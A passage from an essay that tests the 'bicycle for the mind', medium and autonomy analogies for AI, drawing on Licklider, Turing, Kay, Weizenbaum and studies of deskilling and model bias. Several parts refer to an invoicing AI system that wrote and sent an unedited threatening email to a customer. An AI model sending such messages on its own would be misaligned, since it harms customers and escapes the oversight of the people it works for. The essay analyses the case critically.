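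Jobs had been working on this comparison for about ten years. *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) describes a talk from around 1980 in which he begins the analogy but doesn't quite finish it. In 1981 Rod Holt, who worked with Jobs on the computer that became the Macintosh, ordered everyone to call it the Bicycle. Hardly anyone did, and Holt gave up after about a month.

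*Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, 1973), an article in the March 1973 issue of *Scientific American*, gives the energy used in walking as about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, and in cycling as about 0.15, a fifth as much. These are small calories, a thousandth of the ones on food labels, so by Wilson's figures a 70-kilo person would use about 52 food calories to walk a kilometre and about 10 to cycle it.

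Wilson adds that a cyclist goes three or four times as fast as a walker. If both figures held at once, the cyclist would use only 60% to 80% as much energy per hour as the walker. In practice, wind resistance rises steeply with speed, so a fast rider uses much more energy than this.

Jobs misremembered the condor. Wilson mentions a horse, a salmon and a jet transport as more efficient than a person on foot, but no condor. Reed (2022), in *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind*, traces Jobs's story to the chart in Wilson's article, confirms that the condor wasn't on it, and notes that Apple had already printed the condor in a 1980 Wall Street Journal advertisement. Jobs also overstated the test by "somebody at Scientific American". Most of the chart came from data compiled by Vance Tucker of Duke University, to which the article added a single point for the cyclist.

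Wilson ranked the cyclist first among all moving creatures and machines, but in 2025 Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler* redrew the chart and placed cyclists only among "some of the most energy-efficient land travelers", roughly in line with swimming animals. The analogy still holds, because it depends only on the difference in efficiency between a person with a bicycle and the same person without one.

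### Effort times gain

A bicycle saves energy mostly by sparing the rider work that walking requires. Muscles use energy whenever they are tense, even if nothing moves, so just standing is tiring. A walker also raises and lowers the whole body at every step, and loses some energy each time a foot hits the ground. Wilson explains that a cyclist sits down, keeps most of the body still and uses the thigh muscles, the strongest in the body, in a smooth rotation. The bicycle supplies no energy of its own. Ivan Illich, who used the same figures in *Energy And Equity* (1978), called it "the perfect transducer" for matching a person's energy to the resistance of the road.

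The relation is a multiplication:

result = effort × gain

If walking has a gain of one, cycling has a gain of five. Engineers can raise the gain by changing the gears. One turn of the pedals moved the French velocipede of 1863 perhaps ten feet, while a modern bicycle goes sixteen feet or more. But if the rider doesn't turn the pedals the distance is zero, whatever the gears. (Coasting downhill looks like an exception, but somebody had to get the bicycle up the hill.)

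Machines also multiply mistakes, so a cyclist who goes the wrong way for an hour ends up much further from home than a walker would. The multiplier can even be less than one, in which case the tool reduces a person's ability. In 1962 the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart taped a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. Siegel, in *getting rid of the brick*, describes how they struggled to form single letters and had no effort left for what they wanted to say. Siegel thinks much of today's software hinders people in the same way, but they have stopped noticing.

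Unlike a bicycle, a car has its own source of power. The driver controls the engine but doesn't contribute to the work, so a frail driver and an athlete will arrive at the same time. In the terms used here, a bicycle amplifies the traveller's ability to move, while a car substitutes for it. The driver still steers, so a car remains a tool in the narrow sense even though it isn't an amplifier. Huahai's programmer, who directs a language model closely and checks everything it produces, may well be more like a driver than a cyclist. A taxi passenger gives up the steering too and only names the destination, which is roughly what the employee did with the overdue invoices.

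Some vehicles are powered by both the rider and a motor. The software engineer Greg Wilson, quoted by Watters in *Derailleur of the Mind*, suggests that if a computer is a bicycle for the mind, then large language models are like e-bikes. In his comparison, they take many people up hills they couldn't have climbed before, but they endanger pedestrians and ordinary cyclists, do more environmental harm than the bicycles they replace, and give companies another way to hollow out local businesses. The rider of an e-bike still pedals, but gets further than by pedalling alone.

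This suggests a better use for McLuhan's idea of numbness than his own. A rider who can't feel how much of their speed comes from the motor may well overestimate the strength of their own legs. A writer who has spent a year accepting a model's suggestions could similarly struggle to say how much of the fluency is their own.

### What the bicycle was for

Watters herself objects to the slogan's purpose. She argues that the goal was still efficiency and productivity, even though the slogan sounded different from IBM's promises of a more efficient workplace. In one of his earliest comparisons with the bicycle, Jobs said the personal computer would do as much for the individual as big computers had done for corporations in the 1960s and 1970s. Watters thinks this meant bringing "the ideology of optimization from the job into the home".

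She is right about the measure, because calories per kilometre show how little energy someone uses to travel but not whether the journey was worth making. Similarly, a person who answers twice as many emails may only receive more replies. But people also ride bicycles to get to the sea, and the gain in efficiency doesn't oblige them to ride to the office. Her objection therefore weakens Jobs's sales pitch, but not the claim that these machines multiply human ability.

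Jobs also left out most of what Wilson had praised. Wilson called the bicycle "the most benevolent of machines" because it uses little material or energy, pollutes little, improves the rider's health and kills few people. He was arguing that rich countries should drive less. Every part of a bicycle also has to fit the human body, which keeps the machine on a human scale. These were good reasons to admire bicycles in 1973, but few of them apply to a large AI system running in a data centre, even if its gain is high.

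Another part of Wilson's history suits computers rather well. He quotes the inventor Hiram P. Maxim, who thought nobody built motor vehicles earlier because the bicycle had not yet shown people what independent long-distance travel was like. The bicycle created a demand for such travel that it couldn't satisfy, which led to the car. Several early car makers, including William Hillman, R. E. Olds and William Morris, started out making bicycles.

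Reed's essay contains a small version of the same change from bicycle to car. Reed, who spent some forty years designing supercomputers, argues that a computer is unlike a pulley or a telescope because it can help with almost any intellectual work. (Alan Kay's claim that the computer is a medium also starts from this breadth.) Reed writes that the bicycle for the mind can help a person write sonnets "(or via AI, write them itself)". A computer that writes the sonnets itself may be a fine machine, but it no longer multiplies a person's effort as a bicycle does.

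### Licklider's graphs

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became influential in early computing, had worried about this difference twenty years before Apple's advertisement. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for older arrangements in which a person supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. By 1960, he thought, automation had reversed some of these arrangements. In certain large computer systems, the remaining human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". Karl Marx had noticed something similar in factories. Dispatches' *Slow Dancing with the Machine* quotes a passage in which he says that the worker makes use of a tool,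 but the machine makes use of the worker.

Licklider hoped for a third arrangement, a symbiosis between people and computers like the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's fruit. In Licklider's version, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the unlikely situations that no program had provided for. Computers would calculate, plot, search and test hypotheses against data. He also expected computers to suggest courses of action, and admitted that in many operations it would be hard to separate the human's contribution from the computer's.

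He had a personal reason for wanting this. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and then saw the answer as soon as they were finished. If a computer had done all of that preparation, he could have done between six and seven times as much actual thinking in the same hours, a larger gain than the bicycle's.

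The example also shows that the same machine can both amplify and substitute for human abilities. A computer that draws Licklider's graphs replaces his plotting and amplifies his research. Whether to call it a bicycle or a car depends on which ability one has in mind. People who argue about AI often miss this because one is thinking of the ability to produce a novel and the other of the ability to write its sentences.

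It also matters whether the person still needs the ability that the machine replaces. Plotting by hand was tedious, and Licklider probably didn't need to stay good at it. But some tedious work teaches people things they need for the interesting part, as when someone copying out measurements notices that one is impossible. Licklider treated the 85% as if it included no such learning, and he studied only himself.

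He didn't expect the arrangement to last forever, conceding that machines would probably do most thinking better than people in the end. He cited an Air Force study group that thought machines might do significant military problem solving alone by 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years for symbiosis, though he said it could be "10 or 500".

### Taking the machine away

If a machine amplifies an ability, its users should still have the ability when they stop using it. Researchers can check this by giving people an AI system, taking it away and measuring what they can do alone.

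Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group had only their ordinary materials. A second had a chat program much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a tutoring version of the same model, instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chat program scored 48% higher than those without AI, and the pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The pupils who had practised with the ordinary chat program scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

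The ordinary program seems much like a car, because it got pupils through the exercises without the effort the exercises were meant to produce. The tutor avoided the harm, but pupils who did far better in practice with it had no clear advantage in the exam, so it is hard to call it a bicycle for learning either. Since both versions ran on the same model, the difference must come from their instructions and from how pupils used each version. That model, GPT-4, dates from 2023 and is much weaker than the models of late 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes in its explanations, but pupils would also have less reason to check its answers.

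People who already have a skill may be in a different position from those still learning it. The doctors in the bowel examination study that Engen cited against the tool view were very experienced. In that study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. On some days it switched on automatically and on others it stayed off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

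Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations and had been practising for nearly 28 years on average. If three months of part-time help from AI could make such experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas, that would be good evidence for McLuhan's idea of amputation.

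The result calls for caution because the researchers didn't assign patients to "before" and "after" at random, and the groups differed. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but its patients were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. After adjusting for sex and age, Budzyń and colleagues still estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later group. However, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument. Doctors who hurried on the days without AI would have found less even if their skill had not changed.

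Zhou also discusses the possibility, raised by Budzyń and colleagues, that trials overstate AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already used AI and become worse without it. With AI, pooled trials suggest, doctors find adenomas in about 45% of patients, compared with 37% without it. If the comparison doctors' skills had declined in this way, some of that difference would come from harm AI had already done. A bicycle would similarly look more useful in a race against people whose legs had weakened from cycling. Zhou thinks it is difficult to establish whether this happened without checking the design of each trial.

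A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

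| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but in the adjusted analysis they performed no better or worse after it was removed than before they had used it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Their results are consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may rely on AI while it is available and recover once it is gone. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, which would fit this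 explanation.

The Norwegian result is somewhat weaker for the beginners. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage, and since that stage came on average about two years after they started, ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that trainees taught with AI did better later, but they studied only six doctors and looked back at existing records. AI can probably change how doctors look for abnormalities while they are using it, but the evidence for lasting damage is thin. Sánchez, who appraised the Polish study, concluded that before-and-after evidence of this kind can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

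These detection systems are also narrow image-recognition programs, not language models, and were installed from late 2021 onwards. They can find nothing unless a doctor guides the camera properly, which makes handling the instrument resemble pedalling a bicycle. But the system does part of the looking, so it can amplify the doctor's handwork while replacing some of the doctor's attention.

### When the machine does better alone

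Sánchez describes a randomized trial that fits the bicycle analogy even less well. Doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A bicycle needs a rider, and it takes the rider further than they could go on foot. In this trial, the model did best working alone, and doctors who used it did almost no better than those who didn't. The doctors may have ignored good suggestions, or not known how to ask for them. This was a single trial with a model from 2023, and somebody had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic. Still, it shows that a person working with a capable machine doesn't necessarily do better than either would alone.

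In programming, the measured effect of AI depends on what is counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Besides writing code, someone has to decide what the program should do, test it, and persuade people to use it.

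Speeding up one step of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose that writing code takes up a third of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this third 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes about 79% of the time it took before, and a team can release about 27% more. Real teams won't divide their work so neatly, and some of the extra code may be bad. Judging by the download figures, some releases also seem to have had no users.

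### Who is pedalling?

Using AI is like riding a bicycle when the person exercises the ability that matters and would get nothing useful without that ability. This is true of a historian who asks a model to find weaknesses in an argument she has already worked out, because she would gain very little if her argument were poor and she could not judge the objections. It is also true of Licklider's scientist with the automatic graphs, as long as research is the ability that matters, and of a programmer who uses a model to explore a design he understands well enough to reject.

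Other uses are more like driving a car. A traveller can have a menu translated without knowing the language, and her ignorance doesn't make the translation worse. The pupils who used the ordinary chat program likewise got their answers without doing the mathematics. This is still true when the user gives more detailed directions. Someone who writes very detailed instructions for an essay is directing the work and may deserve credit for that, but isn't practising essay writing.

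Replacing human effort with a machine is often reasonable. The traveller doesn't need to learn the language to order lunch, and someone who has to cover two hundred kilometres by noon is better off driving than cycling. Substitution becomes a problem when the effort was the purpose, as it is for a pupil, or when the person must be able to take over, as a doctor must when the detection system is off or has missed something. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep that ability can have them regularly work without AI and check how well they do.

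## The blank medium: the computer as material that programs shape

A bicycle does little besides carry its rider, but a computer can work out a payroll, play chess and edit a film without anyone changing its parts. Someone who opened the case could not tell which of these jobs the machine was for. People therefore often compare the computer with a blank sheet of paper, which has no particular job until somebody writes on it.

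Early calculating machines were more like hammers. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to produce tables of numbers for sailors and astronomers. In *Notes by the Translator*, her 1843 commentary on Babbage's machines, Ada Lovelace describes the Difference Engine as an engine for functions whose seventh difference is zero. Square numbers are a simpler example. The gaps between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those are always 2, so a machine that can only add can extend the table indefinitely. The Difference Engine could only do the same for longer formulas. Babbage's next design, the Analytical Engine, would have carried out any series of operations punched on cards, but he never finished building it.

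### One mechanism, two programs

Alan Turing worked out how general such a machine could be in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He wanted to settle whether any definite method could tell which mathematical statements can be proved. He first had to say what a definite method was, so he imagined a person calculating on paper and reduced the process to its simplest parts.

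Turing's machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, which serve as a simple memory. Its state and the symbol on the scanned square determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another state.

Suppose all a mechanism does is read its state and the symbol in front of it, find the matching line in a list of rules, carry out its instructions, and start again in the state given at the end of the line. Here are two such lists, the first a shortened version of Turing's first example.

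| Program | State | Symbol on the square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 1 | Anything | Write 0, move right | 2 |
| Alternate | 2 | Anything | Write 1, move right | 1 |
| Add | 1 | 1 | Move right | 1 |
| Add | 1 | Blank | Write 1, move right | 2 |
| Add | 2 | 1 | Move right | 2 |
| Add | 2 | Blank | Move left | 3 |
| Add | 3 | 1 | Erase it | Stop |

With the first list and an empty tape, the mechanism prints 010101 and so on forever. For the second list, somebody writes two 1s, a gap and another 1 on the tape, then starts the mechanism at the left. It passes over the two 1s, fills the gap with a 1, passes over the last 1, reaches a blank, steps back and erases the 1 there. Three 1s remain, so it has added two and one. The mechanism works the same way both times, and only the list is different. The mechanism doesn't determine what the 1s stand for, which could be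 sheep or invoices.

Turing next put the list itself on the tape. He showed how to write the rules of any such machine as a string of letters, and then as a single number. The number for his alternating machine begins 3133253. He then described the universal machine, whose own rules never change. It reads the description of another machine, looks up what that machine would do in its present state, records the result on the tape, and repeats. It prints 010101 when given the description of the alternating machine, and behaves as a different machine when given a different description.

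The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* points out that beyond a certain modest level of complexity, a machine needs only more storage to do harder tasks, not a more complicated design. Modern computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, so the same laptop can do the payroll and play chess.

A universal computer can't do everything. Turing proved in the same paper that some precise questions have no general method of solution. For instance, no method can determine for every machine, given its description, whether it will go on printing digits for ever.

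### Paper, clay and the Dynabook

Turing's machine printed numbers, and it took decades for computers to become a medium for drawing pictures or composing music. The essay *Alan Kay's Universal Media Machine* gives much of the credit to the group Alan Kay led at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s. In 1977 Kay and his colleague Adele Goldberg described the Dynabook, a computer the size of a notebook that everyone would own. They had only a mock-up, but more than two hundred people had tried a bulkier "interim" version. A twelve-year-old girl wrote her own painting program on it, and other users wrote programs to edit music and simulate hospital queues.

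Kay and Goldberg explained their plan by contrasting cars and television sets with paper and clay. The makers of cars and television sets try to anticipate what people will want, and anyone who wants something else has a lot of work to do. The makers of paper and clay anticipate very little, so people use these materials in ways nobody planned. Kay and Goldberg thought a computer designed around everyone's needs in advance would end up as a "feature-laden hodgepodge", so they left much of the designing to users and gave them a programming language to do it in.

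In 1977, Alan Kay and Adele Goldberg called the computer a "metamedium" because it can imitate paper, paint, film or a piano, and people can use it to make other media, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also thought it had an advantage over paper because it can respond to questions and experiments. Kay went further in 1984, writing that the computer "is not a tool, although it can act like many tools".

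Kay was right about the computer on its own, which serves no particular purpose until it has a program, but hardly anyone uses a computer without one. A person removing a scratch from a scanned photograph directs a program from one moment to the next, which makes the program a tool in the narrow sense. Kay had earlier hoped that the personal computer would be both a medium and a collection of tools, which seems a better description than his later one.

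*Alan Kay's Universal Media Machine* also points out that imitating a medium differs from imitating the weather. Someone simulating a storm wants the computer to add nothing, while someone simulating a book may welcome additions such as search. Kay said he wanted "magical paper". A digital photograph can look exactly like a traditional one, but its owner can alter it or send it abroad in seconds. People therefore use it differently, even though its maker does not decide what the picture shows.

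### Cut-and-paste and Photoshop

Michael Nielsen (2015), in *Notes on the Dynabook*, finds in Kay's work a distinction between tools, which solve very specific problems, and media, which support a broad class of creative work. Cut-and-paste and the lasso that selects part of a picture are tools, while Photoshop, Microsoft Word and the web browser are media. His test for a medium is whether you can imagine using it to build a significant creative project.

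Appleton, who regards a camera as a tool for working in the medium of photography, might well call Photoshop a tool too. Whether something counts as a tool or a medium probably depends on scale, since the lasso is a tool within Photoshop and Photoshop is one of many programs within the computer. But Nielsen's distinction helps in deciding what a designer is responsible for. The designer of a lasso knows roughly what people will do with it, whereas the designer of Word can't foresee the letters, contracts and ransom notes that people will write, so it makes little sense to ask that designer to explain one of them.

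A language model seems to pass Nielsen's test, because people have written whole books with one. But he adds that a medium typically takes generic inputs, which the user turns into an output they have imagined. The employee with the overdue invoices gave the model a short instruction and had not imagined the threatening email it produced, so the model does not fit this description.

### The blank screen and the inkblot

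Stephen Talbott (1995), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, calls the computer "a template, a blank screen". He says that because it can become almost any tool, the machinery itself is in a sense scarcely worth discussing, and everything depends on what people bring to it and which of its possibilities they choose. On this view, a person who is angry with a computer is really angry with other people. If a program is obstructive, he says, software engineers designed it that way, and computer scientists designed the languages that limited the engineers.

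Talbott then questions his own comparison. He says the computer calls for "what computes" and so encourages people to reduce their experience to quantities and logic. He admits that people were passionate about doing this centuries before computers, and concludes that the computer is both an expression of human beings and a force acting on them.

Paper has biases of this kind too. It suits a list of debts better than the tone of voice in which someone promised to pay. A printed form with boxes for income and rent leaves no room for an explanation, but the applicant still writes the answers. A medium can therefore favour certain kinds of content without supplying any.

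Sherry Turkle's *Computer as Rorschach* (1980) compared the computer to an inkblot test, in which a psychologist learns about people's concerns from what they see in ambiguous blots. One of the programmers she interviewed, a university professor who had once been a hacker, liked huge programs that were almost out of control. Another, an engineer who felt like "a cog" at work, had built a small computer at home, where he chose every project himself and documented each step. Turkle thought the machine allowed both attitudes because each line of a program is simple, while the whole can be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

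Turkle also found that people talk about computers when the real subject is something else. An airline clerk facing an angry customer with no seat says "Our computer fouled up". This lets the clerk sympathise with the customer without criticising her employer, whose policy may have caused the trouble. Turkle saw this as a serious problem because people who blame the computer may never ask about the organisation behind it.

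But she thought the comparison with inkblots had a limit. Computers are "powerful social actors", and what people believe about them influences teachers, engineers and governments. Unlike an inkblot, a computer can also affect people whatever they see in it, for example by cancelling a flight. She accepted that the computer is a tool, adding that people make tools and tools in turn make people.

### Looking for the author

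If a computer is like paper, whoever wrote the program is responsible for what the computer does, much as the author and publisher of a libellous book are responsible for it and the paper mill is not. The analogy works well for a payroll program that underpays night staff. Somebody chose the rule for night pay, or copied it wrongly, and the computer followed it. Like the book's author, that person is to blame because they could have written something else.

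Large programs make it harder to identify an author. Turkle describes systems that successive teams have written, rewritten and patched over many years, until nobody can predict what a change would do. Someone wrote each line, but no one understands the whole program. Several students she interviewed dismissed the problem with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", as if an incomprehensible program just meant that someone had written bad code. Turkle blames unstable teams, the way managers delegate authority and programmers who have little commitment to the organisation. Such a program is better compared with a newspaper than a novel, and the organisation should be held answerable for what it publishes.

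The medium analogy still fits this case, since newspapers are also printed on paper. It would fit much less well if some of the content had no human author.

### What the machine originates

In her Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If she was right, everything in the machine's output ultimately comes from a person.

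More than a century later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a version of her remark, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to object that the surprise came from his own mind and not from the machine, but he thought being surprised takes the same mental effort whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He also thought the claim that machines can't surprise us rested on the mistaken assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

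Turing's 1936 work supports this last point better than his anecdote does. It showed that no general method can tell whether a program will go on printing digits for ever, so a programmer may write every rule and still be unable to foresee what the rules will lead to. But Lovelace was talking about where the results come from, not whether anyone can predict them. The answer to a long sum can be surprising even though the calculator originated nothing.

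Turing's reply about learning is stronger. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than one for an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, among other methods, and would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Nobody would have written the rules it ended up following, so it would be misleading to say that it did only what people knew how to order it to do.

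The education still came from people, as a defender of Lovelace could answer, but a teacher who rewards good answers hasn't composed them and may not notice what else the pupil has picked up. Turing's notebook is also blank only at the beginning, and a person who uses the machine after its education finds many pages already filled.

### What training puts into a model

A large language model runs on ordinary computers, which are still universal machines that will follow any program. Models differ from one another mostly in their parameters, a very large collection of numbers. Developers first set these numbers more or less at random, and a model in this state produces gibberish and is about as blank as Turing's new notebook.

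The first stage is pretraining. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word or piece of a word, and compares the prediction with the actual text. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model contains an estimate of which words tend to follow which, over long stretches of text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call this an imperfect representation of language that still holds a surprising amount of information.

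If many of the letters about late payment in the training text threaten legal action, the model will tend to make the same threat when someone asks it for such a letter, unless later training or the request prevents this. The invoicing system may have got its threat this way. If so, the threat came from people, as Lovelace would have expected, but they had never heard of the firm or its customer.

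Pretraining also makes a model better at some cases than others. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may give no sign that a case is unusual.

In later training, developers make the model follow instructions and behave as they prefer. They show it examples of good answers, and Farrell and colleagues say that tens of thousands of people rate its outputs so that developers can adjust it towards higher-rated answers. Developers also set problems whose answers a program can check, such as programming tasks, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Finally, before the user types anything, the company that runs the product often adds its own instructions, which the user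 doesn't see.

### Opinions nobody asked for

Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, studied the opinions that models express without being asked for them. They took about 3,900 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between users and chatbots. They combined these in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wordings to produce 2.49 million prompts. This design is better than a political questionnaire because people mostly ask chatbots for help with writing, and a model's leaning may appear under only some wordings.

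They found that leanings on particular issues were common in ten leading models and persisted across different requests. The models mostly leaned in the same directions. On a subset of the issues, all ten were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. The prompts were all in English, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so the leanings may well have changed. It is also unclear from the study whether a leaning came from the original text, the raters or a company's decision.

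Sometimes the decision is easier to identify. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, though the training is patchy. A blank sheet of paper has no such restriction on what people can write on it.

A default is only what the user gets without asking for something else. Someone who wants an essay against a policy can usually get one, even if the model's essays tend to favour the policy when the user doesn't specify a side. As with Huahai's compiler, the more the user specifies, the better the comparison with paper fits. A printed form can also be biased, but unlike an AI agent, it can't write to a user's customers while the user is away.

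Defaults can also make many users' work more alike, which blank paper doesn't do. Ten thousand people who buy paper from the same mill will still write different letters. If they all give the same model short instructions, their letters will probably have more in common, and switching to a rival company's model won't help much if its defaults are similar. Farrell and colleagues similarly worry that large models could make culture more uniform, because the models are most accurate about what is common in their training data. But they also think people could design systems to bring out the variety in that data, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate one another.

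### A medium full of other people's writing

Farrell and colleagues keep much of the medium analogy but do not treat the medium as blank. They argue that people should see large models primarily as a cultural and social technology rather than as intelligent agents, because the models let people use information that others have accumulated. Writing, print and internet search are earlier examples. Shalizi, writing on his own site as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and he considers language models more a new form of information retrieval than minds.

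Farrell and colleagues use "social technologies" to mean institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which also work by simplifying what many people know. Buyers can learn something from a price about how scarce a product is without knowing how it was made. A language model condenses a huge body of writing in a similar way, and loses a lot of detail. Their best example is a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a covering letter. The applicant is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues put the chatbot's personality in the same tradition as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, fictional characters through whom people pass on information.

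This view explains the defaults far better than the analogy with blank paper. It also gives people a reason to ask who produced the summary and who gains from it. Farrell and Shalizi describe how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical. A company that decides which text to train on and what its raters should reward has similar power, and outsiders have at least as much trouble seeing its decisions.

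The argument is weaker when it denies that these models are agents. Farrell and colleagues say that large language models are no more like agents than library card catalogues are, but a language model can be set up to email customers, which a card catalogue can't do. They were writing in March 2025, mainly about models that produce text and images, not about AI agents. Training on problems with checkable answers is another difficulty, because a model that finds a working solution by trial and error may learn a method that wasn't in anyone's text, and "summary" would then understate what the model contains.

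They could reply that markets and bureaucracies also produce outcomes that nobody ordered. In their account, central banks before 2008 watched a few key figures and mostly overlooked the housing market, where instability built up until it set off a financial crisis. Explaining this doesn't require supposing that the banking system had intentions. The reply is fair, but making it means giving up the simplest attraction of the medium analogy, that one could always find the person who wrote the words.

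The people who wrote the old debt-collection letters may have supplied the threat, but nobody would blame them for the email, since they had no say in where their sentences would end up. The firm and the companies behind the system did have some say. Nobody edited the invoicing system's emails, and Farrell and colleagues point out that print acquired editors and libel laws only because people worked hard to establish them.

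## Machines that run on their own: the case against calling AI a tool

The invoicing system wrote its letters and sent them, whereas blank paper does nothing until someone writes on it, and a finished letter stays on the desk until someone posts it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, thought that computers differ from most other machines because they can run unattended.

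### The clock and the thermostat

Weizenbaum divided machines into autonomous and nonautonomous ones. He defined an autonomous machine as one that runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, without needing sensors or a driver. A clock is autonomous because its workings model the movement of the planets, so unlike a sundial, it can keep time in a cellar. He considered the computer the supreme example because people can put models of almost unlimited complexity into it.

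The definition explains why a computer can do without the constant attention that a hammer needs, but it gives odd results for machines that sense and respond. A thermostat depends on a reading of the room and a driverless car on its cameras, so by this definition both are less autonomous than a clock. An AI agent would lose some of its autonomy every time it read a customer's reply. Most people would call these machines more autonomous than a clock, because they can detect a change and adjust to it, while a clock that runs slow will go on running slow until somebody resets it.

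Weizenbaum had defined autonomy in a version of its weakest sense, as running without step-by-step direction. But in the same essay he used the word in a much stronger sense when he described an autonomous human being as an individual "with deeply internalized values". He found it strange that people idolized autonomy in machines just when the psychologist B. F. Skinner was questioning it in human beings. It is less strange once the two senses are separated, since the autonomy a clock has is not the kind Skinner wanted to deny in people.

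Weizenbaum's main worry, about systems like the ones that selected targets in Vietnam, didn't depend on either sense. Teams of programmers had patched these systems together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and nobody understood it or could safely change it. His father used to appeal to the highest authority by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such authors, he wrote, and responsibility had "altogether evaporated". Philosophers now discuss a similar worry as the responsibility gap. Officials can give up their decisions in this way even if the machine decides nothing, as people do when they toss a coin.

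### Too fast to correct

Weizenbaum took part of this argument from Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and the conclusion that people can always step in and change what it is doing.

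His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by features its programmer had chosen, such as the pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing, used the record of past games to work out which weighting of these features went with winning, and then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer with a strategy that came from the games.

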